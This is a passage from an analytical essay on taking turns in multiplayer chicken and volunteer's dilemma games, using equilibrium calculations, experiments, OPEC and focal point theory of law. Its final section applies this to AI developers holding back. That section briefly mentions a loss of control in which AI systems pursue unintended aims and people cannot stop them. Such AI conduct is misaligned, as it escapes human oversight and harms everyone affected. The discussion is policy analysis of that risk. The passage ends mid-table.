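Players can follow this rotation even if they care only about the current round. Exactly two players press on in each round, so every round is one of the ten pure equilibria. C, for example, yields in round 1 because pressing on would give it 5 points instead of 6. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, state the general principle, for a two-player game of this kind, that any sequence of one-round equilibria is also an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, even if everyone knows when the last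 round will be. The players still have to expect one another to keep to the schedule, just as they do with a lottery.

### One player at a time

The group can do better by letting only one player press on in each round. That player gets 13 points and the four yielders get 9 each, so if the players take turns, each averages 9.8 points over five rounds. But each round, taken alone, is no longer in equilibrium, because a yielder who also presses on gets 10 points instead of 9. Only the prospect of losing something in later rounds can deter a yielder from doing this.

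Suppose the players agree that if anyone presses on out of turn, they will all go back to randomising permanently, which gives each of them 6.81 points a round. How strongly this threat deters them depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one point due next round. δ is low if players are impatient or if the game is likely to stop soon.

The most tempted player is the one that has just had its turn, because it has the longest wait for the next. Leave that next turn aside for a moment. By cheating, the player gains 1 point now and loses 9 − 6.81 = 2.19 points in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if

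2.19 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which holds when δ is at least 0.314, so a discount factor of 0.32 is enough. Counting the 4 extra points that the player would have earned at each of its later turns lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.306. Players who value future points fully would therefore keep to the rotation even if the game had a two-thirds chance of ending after each round.

If the players are a little more patient, they don't need to take turns, because the same threat can persuade all five to yield in every round.

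| Pattern | Average payoff | Gain from pressing on out of turn | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two press on, in rotation | 7.6 | None | 0 |
| One presses on, in rotation | 9.8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Everyone yields | 10 | 3 | 0.49 |

The last step adds only 0.2 points per player but triples the temptation, so a group unsure of its members' patience might reasonably stop at one presser.

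Randomising forever also punishes the players who kept to the schedule. They could instead make the cheat yield in every later round and share the two pressing places among the other four. The cheat would then get 6 points a round and the others would average 8. Each of those rounds is a pure equilibrium, so the players don't need patience to carry out the threat, and the discount factor needed to support one presser at a time falls to about 0.25. The group must know who cheated to use this threat, whereas for the first it only needs to know that somebody did. Both threats are harsh responses to an honest mistake. If the players are patient, it may be enough to take away the cheat's next turn, so that it loses 4 points after gaining 1 by cheating.

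### Groups of three in the laboratory

Pairs of players often take turns without any agreement. *It's your turn* (Riyanto and Roy, 2017) lists several experiments in which this happened, including Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir's chicken experiment. Turn-taking is harder for larger groups, because each member has to work out the whole order from what the others do.

In *Take one for the team!* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2016), small groups played the volunteer's dilemma repeatedly. Members with equal costs took turns volunteering, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost did most of it. According to Przepiorka and colleagues, some groups with unequal costs still took turns when the difference was small.

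The first experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues put 192 people into 64 groups of three for 48 rounds. The benefit was again 80 cents and volunteering usually cost 50, but in half the groups one member paid only 30. In groups with equal costs, all three members took turns in 34% of rounds, the same member kept volunteering in 6%, and more than half of the rounds were not part of any lasting pattern. In groups with one low-cost member, all three took turns in only 7% of rounds, and one member kept volunteering in 30%.

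The payoffs help to explain the difference. If a group with a low-cost member took turns, that member would average 70 cents a round and the others 63. If the low-cost member always volunteered, it would earn 50 and the others 80. Taking turns is fairer, but the group as a whole earns 13 cents less a round, and the other two members are worse off.

Przepiorka and colleagues also measured how generous the subjects were, using six choices about dividing money with a stranger, and grouped people with similar scores. The more selfish groups took turns more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite because turn-taking gives equal earnings. Among groups with equal costs, the estimated rate of turn-taking rose from 14% in round 5 to 42% in round 45 for those with an average score of 15, who were mostly selfish, and from 13% to 29% for those with a score of 30. In round 5, an estimated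 32% of the generous groups had too many volunteers, compared with 23% of the selfish ones. Perhaps selfish players looked for the cheapest way to produce the benefit while generous ones concentrated on helping. In the second experiment, the estimated effect on turn-taking was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Riyanto and Roy found something closer to the opposite in Singapore. Their 231 subjects played for 30 rounds in fixed groups of three. A group needed either one or two contributors to give each member 100 points, and anyone who did not contribute kept their token. In one version, every token was worth 50 points. In the others, the values ranged from 10 to 90 and changed every round. Each member had 60 seconds to contribute and could see immediately when someone else did.

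| Costs | Contributors needed | Groups that took turns perfectly | Rounds with exactly the number needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 | 9 of 13 | 87% |
| Equal | 2 | 8 of 13 | 88% |
| Unequal, known to all | 1 | 0 of 13 | 91% |
| Unequal, known to all | 2 | 1 of 14 | 89% |

Groups with equal costs managed to take turns even when two members had to give way at once. This version is not quite chicken, because a lone contributor gets nothing. When costs were unequal and visible, the members with the lowest costs contributed in over 90% of the rounds that had the right number of contributors. Since the costs changed every round, this rule also shared the burden over time.

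Before the main game, subjects said how much they would give to a different joint project for each amount that others might give. About 18% were free-riders, who would never give anything. Among the groups with equal costs, 11 of the 13 without a free-rider took turns, compared with 6 of the 13 with at least one. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

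The two results may be compatible. In Utrecht the members chose simultaneously, so eager volunteers duplicated one another's efforts. In Singapore they could see who had already contributed, and too many contributed in fewer than 6% of the rounds with equal costs. Generosity may help a group to share the burden fairly once the rules prevent such duplication.

### When costs change and nobody else can see them

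Under a fixed rotation, a player may have to yield on a day when yielding hurts them much more than usual. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied pairs who would jointly do best if only one of them entered a market. Each player privately knew what entering was worth to them. Pairs tended to take turns when these values varied little, but when the values varied a lot, each player entered only if their value was above a cutoff. A cutoff makes better use of what each player knows, but both players may still enter, or neither.

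Riyanto and Roy also ran two treatments of their game with private costs, and only one group in those treatments took turns. Subjects instead used the timing of their contributions as a signal, and many contributed in the first few seconds. When two contributors were needed, the right number contributed in only 68% of rounds, compared with 89% when costs were visible.

*Turn-Taking Mechanisms in the Repeated Volunteer's Dilemma* (Leo 2015) considers a compromise in which two people take turns at a regular task but can swap when the person on duty has a bad day. For illustration, suppose the burden on each person is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under strict turns, the average burden is 0.5. If the two swap whenever the burden would be above 0.5 for the person on duty and below 0.5 for the other, the average falls to 0.375. The lowest possible average is 0.333, which they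 reach if the person with the lower burden always does the task.

It is hard to get people to swap turns honestly, because each would like to exaggerate how burdensome their own turn is. In *Taking turns*, Leo (2017) models a flexible scheme called recurring rotation and tests it with subjects. They came close to the predicted efficiency, but some of their behaviour suggested that they were used to a different arrangement. Leo therefore proposes a second scheme, obligation takeover, which fits that behaviour better. When the burden of a turn is uniformly distributed, this scheme does about as well as the best one that uses payments. Leo describes flexible turn-taking as "surprisingly efficient" for something so simple. These results are for two people, and in a larger group a player who wants to swap also has to find the right partner.

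### Learning to take turns

Players may fall into a rotation without planning it. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (Nunner, Przepiorka and Janssen, 2022) simulates the repeated volunteer's dilemma with three classes of model in which agents repeat actions that were rewarded. Like people, these agents can take turns when costs are equal and settle on a single volunteer when one member's cost is lower. The models fit the human data better when agents cared more about current rewards than future ones, and when sticking to a convention was rewarded immediately. This agrees with the calculation that the first rotation works for players who never look ahead. It also suggests that a long wait between turns could make a rotation harder to learn.

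Learning alone does not guarantee fair turns, however. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) studies devices that share a few radio channels. If two transmit on the same channel, both transmissions fail, so some devices have to stay quiet. When the devices used either of two general-purpose learning algorithms, the same ones ended up transmitting in every round.

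Their solution uses a signal that has nothing to do with the game, such as a common clock. Each device keeps a table with one entry for each value of the signal, and begins by picking a random channel for every value. If it transmits successfully, it keeps that entry. If it collides with another device, it gives up the channel for that value with a fixed probability. A device that is staying quiet listens to a random channel and, if the channel is free, may claim it. The devices settle on a random pure equilibrium for each value, so they move between equilibria as the signal changes.

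The result is fairer when the signal can take more values. If there are two places among five players, and each value's pair is chosen at random, a player's chance of never pressing on is 8% with five values and less than 0.004% with twenty. But players take longer to learn what to do when there are more values. Cigler and Faltings simulated 32 devices sharing one channel, where a device could forget its table and have to start again. With 160 values, performance fell to the level of random access when each device had a 0.01% chance of restarting per round. With 32 values, the system could withstand about ten times as many restarts.

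The devices follow their instructions, but self-interested players might not. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge that a "bully" could keep transmitting until the others gave up, and that this can be prevented only if using the channel lowers a player's payoff.

### Who goes first, and for how long?

A rotation gives everyone the same number of turns, but some players get theirs earlier. In the schedule at the start, A presses on in rounds 1 and 3, while E waits until rounds 3 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's place is worth 3.4 points more than E's, out of a total of about 76. That is probably too little to fight over. But if the game is likely to end after the first round or two, the order matters nearly as much as who yields in a single game of chicken.

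The players therefore need a way to settle the order. In 2000, Venkataraman Bhaskar proposed a method for two players, which Sibly and colleagues summarise. Both players randomise until one presses on and the other yields, and then they alternate. Sau-Him Paul Lau and Vai-Lam Mui later showed that the expected wait before they start alternating grows as the gap widens between the payoff to the player who presses on and the payoff to the one who yields.

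With five players, the first successful round does not fix the whole schedule. If A and B are the first pair to press on while the others yield, two of C, D and E should go next, but the players still have to decide which two. A group that wants to take turns may therefore first need another coordination device, such as a lottery or a list of names, which could settle the order in one step.

A known last round doesn't affect the rotation with two pressers, but it threatens the one with a single presser. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so each yielder would gain a point by pressing on too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, and cooperation fails from the start. The five players can avoid this because chicken has several equilibria with different winners. They could let one player at a time press on until three rounds remain,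 then let two press on in each of those rounds so that everyone gets at least one more turn. Anyone who cheated earlier would have to yield in every remaining round. If players value all rounds equally, a cheater gains 1 point and loses at least 4.

Sibly and colleagues also tested games in which yielding is never a player's best reply in a single round. Under their theory, selfish players may imitate cooperative ones until the last round and then defect. Subjects took turns in these games about as often as in a game where yielding was sometimes the best reply, so a rotation may survive partly because people like to cooperate.

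New members also upset a rotation. If a sixth player joins the worked example on the same terms, two players still press on in each pure equilibrium, but each player now has a turn in only one round out of three. The average payoff drops from 7.6 points to 7.33, so the existing members have a reason to keep the newcomer out of the schedule. When radio devices shared one channel in Cigler and Faltings, newcomers that began by transmitting all the time ended up with about 4.5 times as much use of the channel as the oldest members, while those that began by transmitting only as often as a fair share would allow ended up with about a fifth as much as the oldest members. People may manage the change better. In an experiment by Timothy Cason, Lau and Mui that Sibly and colleagues describe, subjects with experience of taking turns taught inexperienced partners to do the same.

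### A lead that outlasts the turn

Rotation depends on each turn leaving the players in the same position as before. This holds for washing up or for using a good fishing spot for a day, but it may not hold when a firm keeps the customers it wins during its turn.

Suppose that pressing on in round 1 permanently raises A's pressing bonus from 4 points to 6. In round 2, C and D are due to press on and A is due to yield. If A yields, it gets 10 − 4 = 6 points. If A also presses on, three players are pressing on and A gets 10 + 6 − 9 = 7. With a bonus of *b*, A would get 1 + *b* by pressing on, so it refuses to yield whenever *b* is above 5. The rotation therefore breaks if the bonus rises by more than one point.

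With three players pressing on, C and D each get 5 points and either would get 6 by yielding, so one of them should yield. If the other four players accept A's permanent place and take turns in the remaining one, A gets 12 points in every round and each of the others averages 7. They could try to hold A to the schedule by continuing to press on two at a time, which would keep A down to 7 points. But in each of these rounds, C or D could get one more point by yielding.

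B also pressed on in round 1. If its bonus rises to 6 too, A and B fill both places permanently and get 12 points each, while C, D and E get 6. The rotation then ends after one round and becomes the fixed convention it was supposed to replace.

Patience does not solve this problem, because the more A cares about the future, the more it gains by refusing to yield. A would average 8.4 points under the original rotation, or 10.2 if one player pressed on at a time, but it can get 12 by ending either rotation. The earlier threats worked because A could expect to do badly once the rotation ended. With a bonus above 5, A presses on in every pure equilibrium, so the others can no longer threaten to switch to one in which A yields.

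Players who foresee this will treat the first turn as a large advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing on in round 1 would be worth 58 points more than yielding if both leads lasted, whereas the best and worst places in the ordinary rotation differ by only 3.4 points. C, D and E would have no reason to believe a promise that their turn was coming, so they would do better to fight over the first round.

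A temporary lead is less harmful, but it has to shrink to one point or less by the time the player who holds it is due to yield. If pressing on creates the lead, a player who refuses to yield may also renew it. The prospects for taking turns among AI developers therefore depend on how long a lead lasts. Raising everybody's bonus together doesn't help either. With a bonus of 6 for all five players, three of them press on in each pure equilibrium, and the average payoff falls from 7.6 points to 4.6, even though pressing on has become more rewarding.

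In the experiments described here, pressing on in one round never changed a player's later payoffs. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one player's cost of volunteering was always higher. In the second experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues, taking turns was still the most common pattern when volunteering always cost one member slightly more than the others. That member was still better off volunteering than letting the group get nothing, and it gained no advantage in later rounds when others volunteered. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Kloosterman and Mago, 2023) found that pairs mostly took turns when their costs were equal, but behaved in very different ways when one player's cost was permanently higher.

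## What do leaders, first movers and official announcements add?

Somebody has to start a rotation, and a custom needs a first occasion that people remember. One person often provides that start, which people call leadership, but the word covers three different acts. A player may choose before the others and leave them to adapt, or may yield and hope that others will do the same. Somebody, often an outsider such as a judge or a regulator, may also announce who should yield. In chicken, a leader who yields as an example can make the group worse off.

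### Choosing before the others

Suppose the five players in the worked example choose one after another, from A to E, and each sees all the earlier choices. We can work out what they will do by starting with the last player and reasoning backwards, a method called backward induction.

E knows how many others have pressed on. If *k* have, E gains 3 − 2*k* points by pressing on, so E does so if *k* is less than two and yields otherwise. D can predict E's choice.

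- If two players have already pressed on, D gets 6 by yielding and 5 by joining them.
- If one has, D gets 10 by pressing on, because E will then yield. D gets 6 by yielding, because E will then press on instead.
- If nobody has, D gets 10 by pressing on, with E doing the same, and 9 by leaving E to press on alone.

So D also presses on unless two others already have. There is room for two players to press on, and if A, B or C leaves a place open, a later player will take it. Taking a place is worth 10 points and leaving it is worth 6, so A and B press on, and C, D and E yield.

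The order of play thus determines which of the ten pure equilibria results, and the players who choose last yield. An early player can't reduce the number who press on by yielding. If A yields, B and C press on instead, and A is 4 points worse off.

A single early commitment also helps when the other four have to choose at the same time. If A visibly presses on, the others can each press on with probability 1/6, as they would after a public draw that named A alone. A then expects 10.67 points and each of the others expects 7.33, which is more than the 6.81 each would expect if all five randomised.

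A's commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse until the others have chosen. The usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. If A could still back down, C might press on, hoping that A would. The commitment doesn't have to last after the others have chosen, because once three of them have yielded, neither A nor B wants to change.

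But everybody wants to be early, because each of the two favoured places is worth 4 points more than each of the other three. Players will accept some loss to get one, perhaps by deciding before they have enough information or by skipping preparations. If this competition used up the two places' combined 8-point advantage, the group's total would fall from 38 to 30, and players would average 6 points, less than they would get by randomising.

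Rushing to commit also causes collisions, because three or more players may commit before any of them learns that the others have. The race to commit is therefore another game of chicken, and the players need a way to settle who moves first. An order set from outside, such as the order in which players happened to arrive, avoids this problem, but if players can influence the order, they will just compete over it earlier.

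### Yielding as an example

When a leader openly yields, the others have one fewer rival, which makes pressing on more attractive in chicken. The next table shows what happens if some players yield first and the rest then choose at the same time. Nothing distinguishes the remaining players, so they randomise as long as more than two are left. If only two are left, both can safely press on.

| Players who yield first | Chance that each other player presses on | Average number pressing on | Each leader gets | Each other player gets | Total |
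| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5% | 1.88 | – | 6.81 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 33.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.25 | 4.38 | 7.38 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 100% | 2.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 38.0 |

With one leader, for example, each remaining player faces three others who might press on. The average gain from pressing on is 3 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* is 1/2. The leader gives up 1.8 points and the others gain only 0.2 each, so the group loses a point. A second leader increases the group's loss. The sacrifice helps the group only when a third player joins in, and the three leaders would have to find one another first.

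In the volunteer's dilemma, a single leader is enough. Once somebody has openly volunteered, the others do best to stay out, so the leader prevents both failure and wasted effort, much as visible contributions did in Riyanto and Roy's experiment. The leader helps the others by making it unnecessary for them to volunteer, rather than by inspiring them to follow.

A player who yields first can lead others to yield when each player's yielding makes the next player's more useful. This can happen in a threshold game, where the group gets nothing unless enough players yield. Suppose each of five players gains 10 points if at least three yield, and each player who yields loses 4. A player's choice affects whether the group reaches the threshold only if exactly two others yield, so yielding is worthwhile only if the chance of this is at least 40%. If all five choose at once and yield with the same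 probability, the chance never exceeds 37.5%, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to yield.

If one player yields openly, yielding by any of the other four decides the outcome only when exactly one of the remaining three also yields. The chance of this can be as high as 44%. There is now an equilibrium in which each of the four yields with probability 0.46 and the group reaches its threshold 63% of the time. In that equilibrium, the leader expects 2.3 points instead of nothing. But there is still another equilibrium in which nobody follows and the leader loses 4 points.

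Most experiments on leading by example use public goods games, in which a selfish player never contributes, whatever the others do. *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Gächter and Renner (2018) found that leaders had a large influence on what followers believed and gave. Cappelen and colleagues (2016) found that leadership could raise average contributions, provided the leader received only moderate compensation. Many people like to give when others give, so they have a reason to match a leader's contribution. In chicken, a player who cares only about points has a reason not to yield if the leader yields.

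When the game is repeated, a leader's sacrifice can serve as an offer to take turns, because the leader can stop yielding if nobody else does. Heinrich and colleagues tested this in a preliminary study of two drivers who meet where the road narrows. If both drive on, each gets 10 points. If only one waits, that driver gets 10 and the other gets 20. If both wait, neither gets anything. Unlike in chicken, driving on is never worse than waiting, but pairs again do best if one driver gives way and they take turns.

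Among pairs who stayed together for ten rounds, some players tried to start a rotation by waiting first, and some partners followed, but few pairs succeeded. Both players also waited at the same time more often in fixed pairs than when players met a stranger each round, so fixed pairs did not earn significantly more. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that courtesy needs explicit rules. A player who waits without explanation may be offering to take turns or may be timid, and the partner has to guess which. None of these experiments tested a game of chicken in which one player yields before several others choose, so the losses in the table remain a prediction.

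### Saudi Arabia stops yielding

The oil market of the early 1980s shows what can happen when one member of a group keeps yielding. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) wanted to keep the price of oil high while demand was weak. To do that, some members had to produce less, and each preferred that others did it.

In March 1983 OPEC cut its official price from $34 to $29 a barrel and set quotas for its members. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, took no fixed quota and became the swing producer, meaning it would raise or lower its own output to support the price. Several other members then sold more than their quotas allowed, while producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Norway, increased their output. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to below 2.5 million by the summer of 1985.

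Saudi Arabia's cuts held up the price, but they also removed the other producers' reason to cut. Each cut also gave Saudi Arabia less reason to make the next one. An extra dollar on the price was worth $10 million a day to the country when it produced 10 million barrels a day, but only $2.5 million when it produced 2.5 million.

In the second half of 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up the role and began to sell oil under contracts that tied the price of crude to the value of the refined products. These contracts guaranteed refiners a margin, which encouraged them to buy. Saudi output roughly doubled within months, and by the middle of 1986 the price had fallen from nearly $30 to around $10. In December 1986 OPEC's members agreed on new quotas and a price of about $18, and this time Saudi Arabia took a quota like the other members.

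The other members behaved as players in chicken should, holding out while they expected Saudi Arabia to yield and agreeing to share the cuts more widely only after it stopped. The case fits the theory imperfectly, because many producers never belonged to the group and new supplies would have weakened the price anyway. It is also hard to tell whether Saudi Arabia wanted to discipline the others or needed the revenue. Whatever its motive, the others had come to rely on it to yield, and everyone who sold oil lost money when it stopped.

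### Making one outcome stand out

The person who announces who should yield doesn't have to be one of the players. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argues that law often works this way. Economists usually explain obedience to the law by fear of punishment, and psychologists and sociologists often explain it by belief that the law is legitimate. McAdams accepts both explanations and adds that a law can also create a focal point.

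In an example from Schelling, the traffic lights at a crossing have failed, and a bystander steps into the road and starts to direct the cars. The bystander can't punish anybody and has no official authority. But when the bystander waves one driver on, that driver expects the other to stop, and the other expects that driver to go. Each does best to act on that expectation, so the signal is self-fulfilling. Even the driver who has to wait is better off than in a collision.

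The theory consists of three claims. Many disputes involve some coordination, because both sides would rather give way than fight. In such disputes, a third party who publicly points to one equilibrium makes that equilibrium more likely. Law is often public enough to do this.

McAdams's main example is smoking. Suppose a smoker and a non-smoker want to use the same room, and each would rather give way than have a public row. A rule against smoking makes both expect the non-smoker to insist, so the smoker refrains even if no official enforces the rule. The threat of a row is a kind of sanction, but it comes from the non-smoker rather than the state.

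Anyone might create a focal point, but McAdams gives three reasons why law often does it better. None of them requires people to think the law wise or fair. First, governments and newspapers publicise laws, so each person can expect others to know them. Second, a law tends to stand out from private advice because it is usually the only official message on the subject. Third, officials whose announcements change behaviour will seem to predict it well, and people who notice this will listen more closely next time.

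Two experiments that McAdams cites show how much a message can help players coordinate in easy cases, where everybody's interests agree and nobody loses by following it. In Van Huyck and colleagues (1992), a message from the experimenters raised coordination between two players from 40% to 98%. In Wilson and Rhodes (1997), groups of four coordinated 18% of the time without a leader and 79% of the time when one randomly chosen member could signal a choice beforehand.

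### A spinner, a speaker and a quiz winner

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the second claim with chicken itself. Each player got $1 if both yielded and lost $1 if both pressed on. If only one yielded, that player got nothing and the other got $2. In the mixed equilibrium, each player presses on half the time and expects 50 cents. If both follow a fair public signal, each expects $1 before seeing it, but the player it disfavours gets nothing, which is worse than the mixed equilibrium. The experiment therefore tests the message when the players' interests really conflict.

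Of the 103 undergraduates, 95 played the game and eight only delivered messages. Each player had about nine rounds, each with a different anonymous partner, under one of four conditions. In the first, players received no message. In the second, the experimenter spun a pointer in full view before every round to select one of the two pure equilibria. In the other two, a fellow student called the leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose leaders by lot in one of these conditions and by their scores in a quiz about a recent election in the other. Under the instructions, players could ignore the message.

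The experimenters secretly gave the leaders their messages, in the same random order as the spinner's results, and paid them according to how many pairs followed. The messages therefore had the same content, and only their apparent source differed.

| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

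For players who received no message, the figure shows how often they happened to make the choice a message would have recommended. All three kinds of message raised compliance significantly. Compliance was significantly higher with the quiz winner than with the spinner. It was not significantly higher with the leader chosen by lot than with the spinner, and the two leaders did not differ detectably. The spinner, which everyone knew to be random, raised compliance by more than half as much as the most effective message did. Players followed the spinner 65% of the time, close to the 67% rate at which Duffy and Feltovich's subjects followed a private lottery.

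Players were more likely to follow a message to yield than a message to press on, but even without a message they yielded more often than they pressed on. Messages had about the same effect on both choices. Compliance showed no clear trend from the first round to the last.

The differences among the messages are less certain than the effect of having any message. Each condition had only two sessions, and the statistical tests allowed for repeated choices by the same person but not for the influence that players who met in a session had on one another. If the two players in a pair complied independently, both would follow the spinner 42% of the time and the quiz winner 58% of the time, compared with 26% agreement by chance.

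After the game, subjects rated the fairness of their partners' choices on a seven-point scale. They gave an average of 5.3 to choices that matched the message and 4.5 to those that did not. They thought yielding was fair whether or not the message had recommended it, but pressing on was fair mainly when it had. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people may come to see even an arbitrary rule as legitimate because it coordinates them. Since each subject was sometimes favoured and sometimes not, the result doesn't show how people would judge a rule that always favoured somebody else.

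*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), by the same researchers, tested situations closer to real disputes while holding sanctions and legitimacy constant. In a property dispute, a legal rule influenced compliance only when the situation contained an element of coordination. This supports the theory better than a general rise in obedience would have, because people who obeyed out of habit or respect should have obeyed with or without that element. In a second experiment, on contract negotiation, a default rule (one that applies unless the parties agree otherwise) served as a focal point for their decisions.

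All these experiments involved two parties, and a larger group would need more reliable compliance. Suppose somebody publicly names two of the five players to press on, leaving the other three to back down, and each player complies with probability *q*. A favoured player then expects *q* + 3(1 − *q*) others to press on and should do so only if this is below 1.5, which requires *q* to be above 75%. The quiz winner's 76%, which works well between two people, would barely be enough, and the spinner's 65% would give favoured players a reason to back down. However, rates from pairs may not carry over to groups.

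### Can an announcement work without force?

Laws usually carry penalties, so it is hard to know how much of their effect comes from coordination. According to Nadler (2017), Frederick Schauer argues in *The Force of Law* (2015) that when law changes behaviour, coercion is almost always involved. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, reviews Schauer's book and one by McAdams from the same year, and takes a middle position. He thinks coercion seems to dominate, but a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordination.

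McAdams does not dispute that sanctions are necessary. His theory predicts that an announcement will produce some compliance by itself, but not that it will produce enough. People's payoffs differ, and for an unusually strong fighter the dispute may not be chicken. In the worked example, no announcement will stop a player whose pressing bonus is above 5 points, because that player will press on even if two others are sure to do so. McAdams also thinks that a focal point may not reassure people enough when failing to coordinate would be disastrous. For example, airlines might ground their planes if they had to trust one another to follow an unenforced flight plan.

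McAdams's historical example is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police to enforce their judgments. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment with the help of relatives. McAdams argues that a judgment still mattered because both sides then expected the winner to fight and the loser to give way. Force was still a possibility, however, and the judgment mainly helped people predict who would use it. Ginsburg and McAdams, in *Adjudicating in Anarchy*, extend the argument to international courts, which also lack sanctions of their own.

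An announcement is also weaker when people already follow a custom. McAdams concedes that if everyone drives on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left will probably change nothing. A new rule is most likely to work when there is no settled practice or people are unsure how the existing one applies.

### Rival announcers and unwilling losers

An announcement cannot guide expectations if players hear several that conflict. If one official names A and B to press on and another names B and C, each player can follow the official who favours them, and then A, B and C all press on. The same problem arises when players can choose between age and height. More announcements of the same kind would not help, because players would still not know which one the others meant to follow.

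McAdams illustrates this problem with a choice among three systems of measurement, each of which already has many supporters. One more endorsement makes no difference unless something sets it apart. If religious leaders disagree and the government makes a single proclamation, people may converge on the government's choice. He adds that if several local governments disagree and only one religious leader takes a position, that leader may provide the focal point instead. The advantage comes from being the only source of its kind to take a position, so officials lose it if they contradict one another.

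The player whom an announcement disfavours may also refuse to recognise the announcer. McAdams replies that recognition isn't necessary. A driver who thinks the bystander is a fool may still stop, because the other driver is already moving. But this argument depends on the favoured player pressing on. McAdams and Nadler point out that the favoured player may hesitate, expecting the other to ignore an unwelcome message. If the disfavoured player foresees this, refusing to yield seems less dangerous. Theory can't determine which expectation will prevail, so McAdams and Nadler treat this as a question for experiment.

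People may ignore an announcement if the outcome it recommends is too unequal. Schelling noted that drivers will keep to a white line that is somewhat off centre, but McAdams adds that they will ignore it if one lane is too narrow for a car. In another experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, pairs could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 each, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal outcome for all six rounds, more than half the players ignored it and kept to the equal one, but when the recommendation alternated between the two unequal outcomes, all the players eventually followed it.

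Chicken has no equal equilibrium, so people who reject a fixed announcement risk a collision. That risk may make them more likely to obey, but it doesn't make the arrangement fairer. Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, objects that McAdams mostly considers players who have equal payoffs and can switch roles. In many real conflicts, one side always has more to gain from insisting, and people can't switch roles. Customs based on visible traits such as race or sex may then arise without any law, with the same people yielding every time.

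Wax doubts that a new announcement could easily overturn such a custom, because the people who would gain most from change also risk the most by attempting it. McAdams expects change to begin with people who suffer little from conflict and can therefore defy the custom. Wax thinks it is more likely to begin with people so indignant at their treatment that they accept losses to resist, and that law may encourage them. Nadler has since argued that group life shapes how people interact with law. This helps explain such resistance, since a person who refuses to yield may have the support of others in the same position.

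An announcer can reduce the resistance by favouring different players in turn, as Van Huyck's alternating messages did. But each player who yields then has to believe that the others will still listen to the announcer when that player's turn comes, and that the players who benefited first will give up their places.

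## Do AI developers face a game in which only some need to hold back?

An AI developer can yield by delaying a training run, spending less of its computing power (compute) on research, or limiting how much of that research its own AI systems do. It can also delay the public release of a finished model. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, separates restrictions on research from delays in release. Delaying releases alone doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer keeps building stronger models.

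The disaster that developers would share is usually a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. It would harm the developers that had held back as well as the one that caused it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them. They added that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

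Some AI race experiments leave out this shared harm. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops unsafely and wins may lose its own earnings, but its rivals keep theirs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always develop safely expect 59 points each, and two that never do expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair therefore does better unless the chance of disaster is above 13%. A company that yields in these experiments protects only itself, so they can't show whether some developers would yield for the benefit of all.

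### How much does pressing on pay?

In the five-player example, the size of the pressing bonus determines how many players press on in a pure equilibrium.

| Pressing bonus | Players who press on | Example bonus | Each yielder gets | Each player pressing on gets | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
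| 5 to 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 7 to 9 | 4 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Above 9 | 5 | 10 | – | −5 | −5 |

The players need to settle who yields only when the bonus is between 1 and 9. Above 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no way of designating who yields can hold without enforcement. With a bonus of 10, all five press on and get −5 each, although they would get 10 each if they all yielded. Above 25, all five get more by pressing on together than by yielding together, so they would not want an agreement to yield, though outsiders who shared the damage might.

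Anyone who designates yielders therefore needs to know roughly how large the bonus is. Suppose a regulator thinks it is 4 and tells two developers to press on and the other three to yield. If the bonus is really 6, any one of those three would gain a point by pressing on too. Once one does, the other two do best to yield, but the three may not know which of them will move first.

### Does the risk fall with each yielder?

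In the example, pressing on becomes less attractive as more players do it, because each additional player does more damage than the last. The risk from AI may not grow this way.

Suppose that, leaving the disaster aside, a developer that presses on while its rival yields gains *g* and the rival loses *g*. If both press on, neither gains an advantage. The first to press on imposes an expected harm of *c*₁ on each developer, and the second adds *c*₂. Compared with yielding, pressing on therefore changes a developer's payoff by *g* − *c*₁ if its rival yields and by *g* − *c*₂ if its rival presses on.

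| First developer's damage | Second developer's added damage | Type of game | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
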